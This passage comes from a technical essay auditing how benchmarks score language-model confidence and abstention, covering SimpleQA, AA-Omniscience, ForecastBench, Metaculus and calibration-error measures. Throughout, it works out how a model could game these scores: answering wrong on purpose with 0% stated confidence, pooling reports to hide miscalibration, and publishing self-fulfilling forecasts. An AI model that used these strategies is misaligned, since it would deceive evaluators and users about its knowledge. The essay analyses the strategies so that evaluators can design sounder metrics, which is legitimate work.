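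Larger models do better. In the four-model test by Kalai and colleagues, abstentions rose with the stated threshold in all cases but one. But without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had abstained on everything. They answered too often given the stated penalties. This could be because their beliefs were too confident or because they did not fully apply the rule, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

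### The SimpleQA F-score

Some benchmarks discourage guessing without setting a penalty. SimpleQA's *F-score*, for example, is the harmonic mean of two rates. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, C/N is its ordinary accuracy and C/A is its accuracy on the questions it attempts. C/N rewards answering everything. C/A has the opposite problem, because its expected value is highest when the model answers only the question it is surest of. The harmonic mean of the two simplifies to 2C/(N + A).

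Suppose a model expects C right answers from A attempts and is considering one more question, which it believes it would answer correctly with probability b. Its current expected F-score is F = 2C/(N + A). If it answers, the expected score becomes 2(C + b)/(N + A + 1). This is higher than F when b(N + A) is greater than C, which means b is greater than C/(N + A), or F/2.

The confidence a model needs before answering therefore depends on how good the model is. To maximize its score, a model with an F-score of 0.8 should answer only when it is more than 40% sure, while a model with an F-score of 0.2 should answer whenever it is more than 10% sure. Weaker models should guess more, which is the reverse of what most users would want. The threshold never exceeds 50%. Adding easy questions to the test would raise it, so a model might answer a hard question in one version of the test and abstain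 in another, despite being equally sure of its answer in both. An evaluator can't fix this by stating the threshold in the prompt, because nobody knows the model's F-score until the test is over.

On the SimpleQA results above, GPT-5-mini has an F-score of 0.23 and o4-mini has 0.21. The more careful model, GPT-5-mini, ranks only slightly higher, even though o4-mini makes far more errors. Guessing raises GPT-5-mini's F-score only if more than about 12% of the guesses are right. When the prompt told it to guess, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, and its F-score fell to 0.22.

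### Net scores and the Omniscience Index

A *net score* subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent example. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, also uses a net score as its main measure. Artificial Analysis (2025), which introduced the test, argued that grading without penalties encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. It made an exception for work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

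*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the Omniscience Index as the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Abstentions count as zero, and so do partly correct answers, such as "25" when the question asks for 24.8. A model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever its answer is more likely to be right than wrong, which means a probability above 50% if answers cannot be partly correct.

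The prompt does not give this threshold. It tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify how much better. A model with a belief of 0.6 could reasonably decide that it doesn't know and abstain, and its expected score on that question would be 0.2 points lower than if it had answered. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains would make the index a truthful metric.

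Jackson and colleagues worry more about a model that abstains on everything. It would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above 0. They suggest a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. This would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%, but a model that never answered would still score 0.

A model that abstains on every question scores zero, which is not really a loophole. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model, and the index should rank it below one that always abstains. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd has a reason to choose a smaller penalty for errors. None of the tested models came close to abstaining on everything; the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

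Scores have since risen well above zero. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, and leaves out those that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. The rate is useful, but it gives no credit for knowledge, so a model can score a perfect 0% by never answering. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the company's *AA-Omniscience* page, which covers the earlier version, was 1%, by a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The model must have abstained or given a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it did not get right.

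Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index does not use the net score. According to the company, the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that never answers therefore gets 5 of these 15 points, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half of them right.

With this combination, a model's total can even fall when it knows more. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Its total is about 8.4 points. If a new version made the same errors but answered the remaining 10% correctly, its accuracy would rise to 78%. But every question it didn't get right would now be a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 100% and its total would drop to 7.8 points. Its net score, by contrast, would rise from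 46 to 56.

### Scoring the whole distribution

In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Burns (2025) objects that error penalties ignore how a model spreads probability across the possible answers. The *Distributional Correctness Score* uses the probabilities a model assigns to every option in a multiple-choice question, including an added "I don't know". It takes the probability on the right answer, subtracts the total on the wrong answers, and multiplies the result by one minus the probability on "I don't know". Scores run from −1 to 1, and full abstention scores 0.

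In an example from the paper, two models both assign 40% probability to the right answer. One assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Burns considers the second model more trustworthy because it puts more of its remaining probability on abstaining.

The audit reaches a different conclusion, because a reporter has to choose its probabilities before it knows the answer. Let k be the probability it puts on "I don't know", and let m be its chance of being right if it picked an answer at random in proportion to its other reported probabilities. The expected score is (1 − k)²(2m − 1). The largest possible m is b, the reporter's belief in the likeliest answer, which it gets by putting all its other probability on that answer. The reporter therefore does best by putting 100% on the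 likeliest answer if b is above 50%, and 100% on "I don't know" if b is below 50%.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two possible answers. Its expected score is 0.16 if it reports those probabilities and 0.40 if it claims certainty in the likelier answer, so the misreport gain is 0.24. The score leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 1, but it also rewards the model for hiding its uncertainty whenever it answers. Adjusting Burns's weights for right and wrong answers changes the threshold for answering but doesn't remove this incentive.

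Burns states that the score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. On this view, asking a model how often each option is correct makes no sense because the questions have fixed answers. But Damani and colleagues pointed out that a model can be unsure about a fixed answer. Users may want to know how unsure it is.

The paper's results are also hard to interpret as overconfidence. Burns tested six fairly small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero. Yet a model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers, with nothing on "I don't know", scores −0.5 on every question even though it favours none of the answers. Five of the six models scored between −0.39 and −0.45 on GPQA, which has four options. They may have been confidently wrong, or they may have had little idea of the answer and failed to express their doubt by putting probability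 on "I don't know", the only option where the score rewards it.

### Averaging over every threshold

No single penalty suits every use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing an elevator's weight limit could kill people. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose can average scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

The model gives its best answer and one probability, p, that the answer is right. The evaluator counts it as answering at every threshold below p and abstaining at every threshold above p. In the reward version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns the threshold, t. Abstentions from p to 1 add (1 − p²)/2 to the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which is the area under the line t between p and 1. If the answer is right, the thresholds below p add another p. The average is therefore 1 − (1 − p)²/2 for a right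 answer and 1/2 − p²/2 for a wrong one. Each is a constant minus half the squared error, so the average ranks reports exactly as the Brier score does.

Honest reporting is therefore the only way to maximize the expected score. For a belief of 0.6, the expected score is 0.68 if the model states 60%, 0.60 if it states 100% and so answers at every threshold, and 0.50 if it states 0% and always abstains.

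The squared error comes from the range of thresholds where a misreport changes the decision. If a model's confidence is 60% but it reports 80%, it still makes the right choice at every threshold below 60% or above 80%. At a threshold t between them, it answers when it should abstain and loses t − 0.6. This loss grows steadily from 0 to 0.2 across a range 0.2 wide, so the total is the area of a triangle, 0.02. Doubling the exaggeration doubles the triangle's width and height, which makes the total loss four times as large.

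The thresholds don't need equal weight. A hospital could put most of the weight on those above 90%, and honesty would still be the only best response as long as every part of the range had some weight. Different weights produce different proper scores. Citing Schervish (1989) and Ehm et al. (2016), Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. Averaging the penalty version instead of the reward version also keeps honesty optimal, but it makes the loss infinite for a wrong answer at 100%, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1.

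With only a few confidence thresholds, the honest report is not the only one that scores best. Kalai and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. At these values, a model that is 60% confident makes the same decisions about when to answer whether it reports 51%, 60% or 74%.

This approach removes one of the problems that Moon found, since the evaluator applies the thresholds and the model only has to state a probability, but it doesn't make the probability accurate. Moon tried a similar method, which took each model's estimate of the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted it using questions with known answers, and then applied a threshold. When the adjustment used the test questions themselves, the method did better at a threshold of 50% than letting the models choose between an answer and "I abstain". When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and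 applied them to another, the method did worse than the models' own choices at a threshold of 75%.

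## Checking scores for stated probabilities

Averaging over every threshold gives the Brier score, under which a model does best by reporting the probability it actually assigns to the event. But the proof takes the event and the outcome as given, so it doesn't cover a model that can choose its own answer, skip questions, influence the outcome or benefit from a grader's mistakes.

### Deliberately wrong answers

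Suppose a developer asks a model for its best answer to a question and the probability that the answer is right, but scores only the probability. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and it states 70%, the expected squared error is 0.21. If the question is about Montreal's population, the model can instead answer 12, state a probability of 0%, and get an error of zero. The stated probability is honest, but the answer is a misreport because the developer asked for the model's best one.

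Damani and colleagues warn that training on confidence alone could teach this trick to models, particularly larger ones. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) still trained one of its comparison models with such a reward, based only on the Brier score. Such a reward is safe only if the model can't change its answer to suit the score, for example because another model wrote the answer.

Damani and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a correct answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Honest reporting (q = p) gives an expected reward of p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. With honest confidence, an answer with a 20% chance has an expected reward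 of 0.04, and the deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

The bonus for being right must be large enough that a model can't earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. If a model states a confidence near 0% and turns out to be right, its squared error is about 1 instead of about 0, so with a bonus below 1 it would have earned more by being wrong. With a bonus of 0.5, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.21 = −0.06, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Damani and colleagues prove that, in general, the bonus must cover the largest extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at the same stated confidence, which is 1 for the Brier score.

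Under the logarithmic score, no bonus for correct answers is large enough to remove the incentive to answer wrong on purpose, because the penalty for being right after stating a confidence near 0% has no limit. With a bonus of 1, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 if it answers honestly, and a higher one if it answers wrong on purpose. The same is true whenever the model is less than about 65% sure. A bonus of 5 lowers that threshold to about 2%. A developer can remove the incentive by limiting stated confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9% and setting the bonus to 7.

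Even the repaired Brier reward rises unevenly with accuracy. Raising the chance of being right from 0% to 10% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Under plain accuracy, each increase adds 0.1. A model trained on the Brier reward therefore gains less from progress on hard questions, although a larger bonus reduces the imbalance.

### Choosing questions and adjusting for difficulty

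*An IRT forecasting model* points out that a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events it chooses to forecast. A forecaster can therefore improve its average by choosing what to answer, even if it states honest probabilities. It expects a squared error of 0.25 on a question it considers a coin toss, but 0.0475 on one where it is 95% sure.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens serves as a probability. The rest come from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed the benchmark's data and code. A model must cover 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark fills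 in missing forecasts as 50%, which gives each a squared error of 0.25. An honest forecast never has a higher expected squared error than that, so a model can't expect to improve its score by skipping questions.

Models released at different times still face different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On the market questions, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. The forecaster's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so honest reporting still gives the best expected score. If the price is 40% and the model's true estimate is 60%, then by that estimate the expected squared error is 0.24 for an honest forecast and 0.28 for the market, which gives an expected adjusted score of −0.04 (lower is better). An honest forecaster's expected adjusted score is always minus the squared difference between its estimate and the price. A model that could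 choose its questions could therefore improve its expected score by picking those where it disagreed most with the market, but the 95% rule mostly prevents this.

The leaderboard then converts the result to a *Brier Index*. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define this index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. They first described it as strictly proper, but corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the square root of the squared error is the absolute error, so a model that believes an event is 70% likely gets its best expected score by stating 100%.

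The incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows. A square root is steepest near zero, so the index rewards gambling on a nearly perfect total. With two independent questions, a model that assigns 70% to each still gets its best expected score by stating 100% on both. With ten, luck averages out more, and the best probability to state is about 72%. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so honest reporting is close to optimal there unless many of the questions depend on the same event.

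A score that rewards truthful reporting can still be a poor measure of a model's own skill. ForecastBench's tournament prompts include the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Copying the price need not be a misreport, since the price may be the model's best estimate, but the score then mostly measures the market's accuracy.

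Dominus calculated that in August 2026, submitting the displayed price unchanged would have earned a Brier Index of 70.93 on market questions. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so they would have done better by simply copying it. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, beat the copying score by 4.67 points, and an AI system called Cassi beat it by 5.67. These margins are relevant to the claim in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, because both the people and the AI systems could start from the same price on market questions.

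### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI bots compete for prizes. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the *peer score* as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. The others' logarithmic scores don't depend on the forecaster's report, so the forecaster maximizes its expected peer score on any question it answers by reporting the probability it believes.

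A bot can gain by skipping a question, because unanswered questions score zero. If it thinks the others know no more than it does, it expects an honest answer to earn a peer score of at least zero, because by its own belief no other report has a higher expected score. But if it has no idea and would say 50%, and it expects the others to have found the answer and put 99% on it, it expects to score about −68 and should skip the question.

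Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores. If it used the average, a bot averaging 18 points would gain by skipping a question where it expected only 5. In the spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions, Metaculus found that two bots had averages good enough for the top five. One had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st, and the other had answered 137 and finished 21st. On a separate leaderboard for AI models, Metaculus runs the models itself, so they can't choose their questions.

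Each bot's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of its total, which slightly favors taking risks. Suppose the other bots all state 50% on a question and one bot's actual estimate is 70%. If that bot has 5,000 points from other questions, a little less than the spring winner's total, its best report is about 70.4%, assuming the other bots' totals stay the same. With 1,000 points, its best report is about 72%. A leading bot might earn 1,000 points in one of the two-week tournaments of about 60 questions that Metaculus (2026) also runs. Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, and these small distortions support that description.

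Questions that can end early need a separate rule. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by the end of Tuesday. A forecaster thinks it has a 20% chance of happening on Monday and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of happening on Tuesday, so the overall chance is 36%. If Metaculus averaged the daily scores only until the question resolved, Monday's score would be the whole average if the event happened on Monday, but only half of it otherwise. The forecaster would then get the best expected score by reporting 47% on Monday. Metaculus instead includes the days after an early resolution in the average, with scores of zero, so Monday always counts for half and 36% is the best report.

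### Scores based on betting returns

Some benchmarks measure whether a forecast would have made money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. It reports the Brier score, a calibration error and an *Average Return*. The return is calculated by betting $1 on "yes" if the model's probability is at or above the market price, and $1 on "no" otherwise.

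If the market price is 60% and the model's actual probability is 70%, a dollar buys 1.67 "yes" contracts with an expected payout of $1.17. The bet is the same whether the model reports 61%, 70% or 100%. A report below 60% would switch the bet to "no" and reduce the expected payout to $0.75. The return therefore works like the zero-one score, with the market price as the threshold instead of one half.

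Average Return also gives a lot of weight to long shots, which makes the results noisy. A model that assigns 6% to an outcome priced at 5% has an expected return, by its own estimate, of $1.20 per dollar, compared with $1.01 for one that assigns 96% at a price of 95%. Of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, GPT-5 had both the best Brier score and the best return, but it got back only 94 cents per dollar. Grok-4 was second on the Brier score and fourth on return.

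*Foresight Arena* (2026) compares a model's Brier score with the market's instead, so a model can get its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. It estimates that even a good model would beat a busy market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on average. Suppose the market probability is 50% on every question and the model correctly gives 60%. The model's average advantage is 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 per question, so it takes about 400 questions for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors.

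### Forecasts that change the outcome

Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The deliberately wrong answer about Montreal violates it because the model controls whether its answer is right. Public forecasts can also violate it.

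Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and worried customers respond by withdrawing their money. The bank has a 15% chance of failing if the system publishes 0% and a 95% chance if it publishes 100%, and the risk rises in a straight line between these points. The only accurate forecast is 75%, because publishing it makes the risk 75%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a *fixed point*.

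Under the Brier score, the fixed-point forecast of 75% has an expected squared error of 0.1875, which is worse than 0.15 for a forecast of 0% and 0.05 for a forecast of 100%. The system scores best by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, because the announcement makes failure almost certain and therefore easy to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, a suitable score can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the evaluator likes, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that no score can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. For yes-or-no events, applying the tangent recipe for proper scores to the curve e^(kb) gives such a score, where b is the belief and k is a large number. In the bank example, the best report is 95% if k is 20 and 79% if k is 100. But with k at 100, the score for a "yes" outcome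 is more than 10⁴¹ times as large after a forecast of 100% as after a forecast of 0%, so a few extreme forecasts would dominate any average.

Developers could instead change what the system optimizes by repeatedly retraining it to match the failure rate that followed its previous forecast, without rewarding it for changing that rate. A forecast of 15% would lead to a rate of 27%, a forecast of 27% to one of about 37%, and so on until the forecast settled at 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this goal, called *performative stability*, leads to fixed points. The final forecast would be accurate but still harmful, because publishing 75% makes the bank five times as likely to fail as publishing 0%.

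*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model of prediction and finds a simple class of scores that remove the incentive to manipulate the outcome. Another proposal is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a bank fails at each possible level of withdrawals. If the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, it can't change those conditional chances.

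An ordinary proper score would still give the system a reason to influence customers. If the bank fails 5% of the time after few withdrawals and 50% of the time after many, honest forecasts have expected errors of about 0.05 and 0.25. The system would gain by keeping customers calm, even if that required a dishonest forecast. A benchmark can avoid this problem by keeping forecasts private until the outcome is known, but that doesn't work if people need the forecast to make a decision.

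### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A proper score rewards a model for predicting what the grader will record, whether or not the grader is right. Suppose the grader rejects a right answer with probability r and accepts a wrong one with probability a. A model that believes its answer is right with probability b maximizes its expected score by stating b(1 − r) + (1 − b)a. If both error rates are 10%, a model that is 95% sure should state 86%, and one that is 70% sure should state 66%. Under the Brier score, the misreport gain is the square of the difference between the model's belief and the probability it states, or about 0.008 in the first case.

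A grader that misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate pulls reported probabilities toward 50%, but a lenient grader encourages overconfidence. If a grader accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is 70% sure of its answer gets its best expected score by stating 76%, and a model that knows its answer is wrong gets its best expected score by stating 20%.

An evaluator who knows the error rates can restore the incentive to report honestly by applying the same formula to each stated confidence before scoring it. When the model states 95%, the evaluator compares 86% with the recorded label. This doesn't work if the error rates vary in ways the evaluator doesn't know about, so reducing the errors is usually better. Damani and colleagues found that mistakes in automatic grading could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical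 answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

Scoring forecasts against a substitute for the outcome creates a similar incentive. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark scored market questions against the crowd's forecast until the questions resolved. Under that temporary score, the best report is the model's prediction of the crowd forecast. If a model's own estimate is 80% but it predicts a crowd forecast of 60%, stating 60% instead of 80% would reduce its expected squared error by 0.04.

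### Ranking answers by confidence

Studies of model confidence often use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

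The earlier model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, with equal numbers of each. If it states those probabilities, its AUROC is 0.74. If it states 99% on the easy questions and 98% on the hard ones, its AUROC is still 0.74, although its Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.29. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so exaggeration that preserves the order doesn't change it. If the model states 70% on every question, its probabilities no longer separate easy questions from hard ones, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

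The model can also raise its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.95 by deliberately answering all the hard questions wrong and stating a 0% chance of being correct on each, though its accuracy falls from 70% to 45%. AUROC is therefore a safe target only if the answers are fixed or the evaluator also rewards accuracy.

Grading errors can distort AUROC even when nobody games it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that random errors can push AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any particular way of measuring confidence, while errors that correlate with the confidence scores do favor some measures over others. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, 70% of each are right, and the grader wrongly rejects half of the right long answers. A confidence measure that depends only on length and scores short answers higher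 should have an AUROC of 0.5, but it would get 0.68 with this grader.

Santilli and colleagues found this kind of bias in practice. They compared eight uncertainty measures across four models and four question sets, changing only the grading method. One measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to look less certain. One grader, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer, and its usual version favors short answers. The measures' ranking changed with the grader. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty measures under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when language models did the grading.

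Four people also checked each of 450 answers. The language-model graders agreed most with these human checks and showed the least length bias, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using language-model graders. They also warn that these graders might share other biases with a model's stated confidence, for example through writing style. An auditor can check for length bias by calculating the AUROC of answer length alone, once with the grader's labels and once with human labels. If the AUROC is much higher with the grader's labels, the grader is probably biased.

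## Checking calibration errors

Calibration errors compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, so unlike AUROC, they can show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. But a model can often lower its calibration error by misreporting. If its beliefs are accurate, its honest probabilities would match the frequencies given enough questions. Because every test has a limited number of questions, the share of right answers usually differs a little from the true probability by luck, and the model can change its reports so that these differences average out.

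### Four ways to measure the gap

Suppose a model states 70% on ten answers and gets six right, then states 90% on another ten and gets all ten right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers with exactly the same stated probability and averages the gaps between that probability and the share that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_v / T) × |v − f_v|

T is the number of reports, n_v is the number equal to v, and f_v is the share of those that are right. Both gaps in the example are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

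*Binned ECE* groups reports that fall in the same interval and compares their average with the share that are right:

binned ECE = Σ (n_k / T) × |r_k − f_k|

Here r_k is the average report in bin k, n_k is the number of answers in the bin, and f_k is the share of them that are right. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the model's average report is 80% and it gets 16 of 20 answers right, or 80%, so the error is 0.

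The *smooth calibration error* weights each miss by a function w of the stated probability and takes the largest average that any permitted w can produce:

smooth error = max over w of (1/T) × Σ w(r_t) × (r_t − y_t)

The report on question t is r_t, and y_t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the weights of two reports can't differ by more than the reports do. The weights for reports of 70% and 90% can therefore differ by at most 0.2, which gives an error of 0.01.

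The *distance from calibration* is the smallest average change to the reports that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance = min over calibrated u of (1/T) × Σ |u_t − r_t|

Swapping the reports on one wrong answer at 70% and one right answer at 90% would make both groups calibrated. The swap changes two of the 20 reports by 0.2 each, so the distance to calibration is at most 0.02.

Theorists introduced the last two measures because a tiny change in a model's stated confidence can make ECE jump. If a model states 50% confidence in each of two answers and gets one right, its ECE is 0. If it instead states 49.9% for the right answer and 50.1% for the wrong one, its ECE is about 0.5, while its smooth error is about 0.0005.

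### Why stating the average looks better calibrated

Suppose the probability of a right answer varies from question to question, spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and a model honestly reports the exact probability each time. No two reports are the same, so each answer forms its own group. The share of right answers in a group of one is either 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. Honest reporting therefore gives an average ECE of about 0.48, and adding questions doesn't reduce it.

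A model that always states 50% puts every answer in one group, so its ECE is the gap between 50% and the overall share of right answers. For T questions, this gap averages about 0.4/√T, or 0.04 with 100 questions and 0.004 with 10,000. Hartline and colleagues, who give this example, point out that even a constant slightly different from 50% scores better than the honest reports. A model that always states 51% is miscalibrated, but its ECE is still far below 0.48.

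Binning reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers n questions whose true probabilities run from 1/n to 1 in equal steps. With m bins, the honest reporter's error is of order √(m/n), while a reporter who always states 50% has an error of order 1/√n.

With 1,000 questions and ten bins, each bin holds 100 of the honest reports. In a bin near 0.5, the gap between the share of right answers and the average report is about 0.04. The gaps are smaller near 0 and 1, and the average gap across all ten bins is about 0.03. The constant reporter's error depends only on the overall share of right answers, which differs from 0.5 by about 0.01. The misreport gain is therefore about 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02.

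To get that gain, the model must change its reports by 25 percentage points on average, which raises its expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.25. The gain shrinks as the test grows. With 100,000 questions and the same ten bins, the two errors are about 0.003 and 0.001. Hartline and colleagues note that some existing measures, including the smooth calibration error, are approximately truthful when the reporter submits all its reports before seeing any results. But an approximately truthful measure can still rank an uninformative model first.

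Hartline and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a reporter replaces all its reports with their average, then ECE, binned ECE with fixed bins, the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration never increase, whatever the outcomes. The reporter doesn't need to know anything about the questions to use this strategy.

Pooling can lower ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the 20-answer example, the model is 10 points too high in one group and 10 points too low in the other. If it states 80% on every answer, its report matches the overall share of right answers. In general, the error after pooling is the absolute gap between the average report and the overall share of right answers. ECE before pooling is an average of the absolute gaps in each group, so it can't be smaller than the error after pooling.

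The overall gap is also a lower bound on the other two measures. The smooth error is the maximum over allowed weightings of the reports, and giving every report the same weight, either 1 or −1, produces the overall gap, so the maximum can't be lower. For the distance, calibrated reports must have the same average as the outcomes, so the reports have to move by at least the overall gap on average.

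A forecaster can lower their expected smooth error by misreporting. For two questions with true probabilities of 25% and 75%, honest reports have an expected smooth error of 0.234, while reporting 50% for both gives 0.188.

Averaging doesn't reduce the measured error of a model that is overconfident everywhere, because it has no underconfidence to offset the overconfidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results. On the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, the model gave an average chance of 61.7% and solved nine, or 10.3%. It was overconfident in every band of probabilities, so its ECE of 0.513 is almost exactly the gap between its average stated chance and its success rate. Stating 61.7% every time would have given about the same ECE.

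Stating 10.3% every time would have brought the ECE to zero and lowered the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.093. But the original reports, though badly calibrated, would be more useful to a mathematician choosing which conjectures to give the model. The model solved three of the eight conjectures to which it gave 80–89%, and only two of the 42 to which it gave 50–59%. Its AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for any constant.

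### Making up for bad luck

A forecaster that sees each result before making the next forecast can do more than average its reports. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a sequence of three-event blocks. In each block, the first event is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. The forecaster knows these probabilities, so its honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%.

The honest forecaster is always right about the second and third events, but the coin tosses rarely split evenly. With 100 blocks, the number of heads differs from 50 by about four on average. Dividing that difference by the 300 forecasts gives an ECE of about 0.013.

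A dishonest forecaster can bring the error to exactly zero:

1. It states 50% for the coin toss.
2. If the toss comes up heads, it states 50% for the second event, which it knows won't happen, and 100% for the third.
3. If the toss comes up tails, it states 0% for the second event and 50% for the third, which it knows will happen.

In every block, the forecaster states 50% twice, and exactly one of those two events happens. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated because it claims not to know something it is certain of. The dishonest forecasts have a worse Brier score, averaging 0.167 compared with 0.083 for the honest ones.

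Haghtalab and colleagues use such examples to measure how far each calibration error is from being truthful. A *truthfulness gap* pairs an error that some strategy can achieve with the higher error that the honest forecaster gets on the same sequence of events. The table gives the gaps they found for total error over T forecasts, leaving out constant factors.

| Calibration error | Achievable by misreporting | Honest forecaster |
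|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | 0 | at least T |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration, interval calibration error, Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0 | at least √T |
| U-calibration error | at most a constant | at least √T |

Maximum swap regret is the most that someone relying on the forecasts could have gained by consistently changing their response to each forecast. The interval and Laplace-kernel errors also relax ECE.

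Dividing these totals by T gives averages, so a total of √T becomes an average of 1/√T, which shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Proper scores have no gap, but the gap for ECE doesn't shrink, because honest probabilities that never repeat put each forecast in its own group, as in the batch example.

The incentive to misreport also exists outside the artificial block example. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's total smooth error grows at least as fast as √T. Another strategy keeps that error below a power of log T, which grows much more slowly.

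A forecaster predicting fair coin tosses can reduce its smooth error by misreporting. Over 10,000 tosses, the number of heads differs from 5,000 by about 40 on average. If there have been more heads than forecast so far, the forecaster can state slightly more than 50% until the totals match, and slightly less if there have been fewer. The smooth error treats 50% and 51% as nearly the same report, so these corrections cancel most of the earlier gap. An evaluator can prevent this by collecting all the forecasts before revealing any results.

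### U-calibration rewards exaggerated uncertainty

People often use forecasts to make decisions, and the *U-calibration error* measures how badly the forecasts could have served them. It is the largest amount by which the forecasts did worse than the best constant forecast, under any bounded proper score:

U-calibration error = max over S of [Σ S(r_t, y_t) − min over b of Σ S(b, y_t)]

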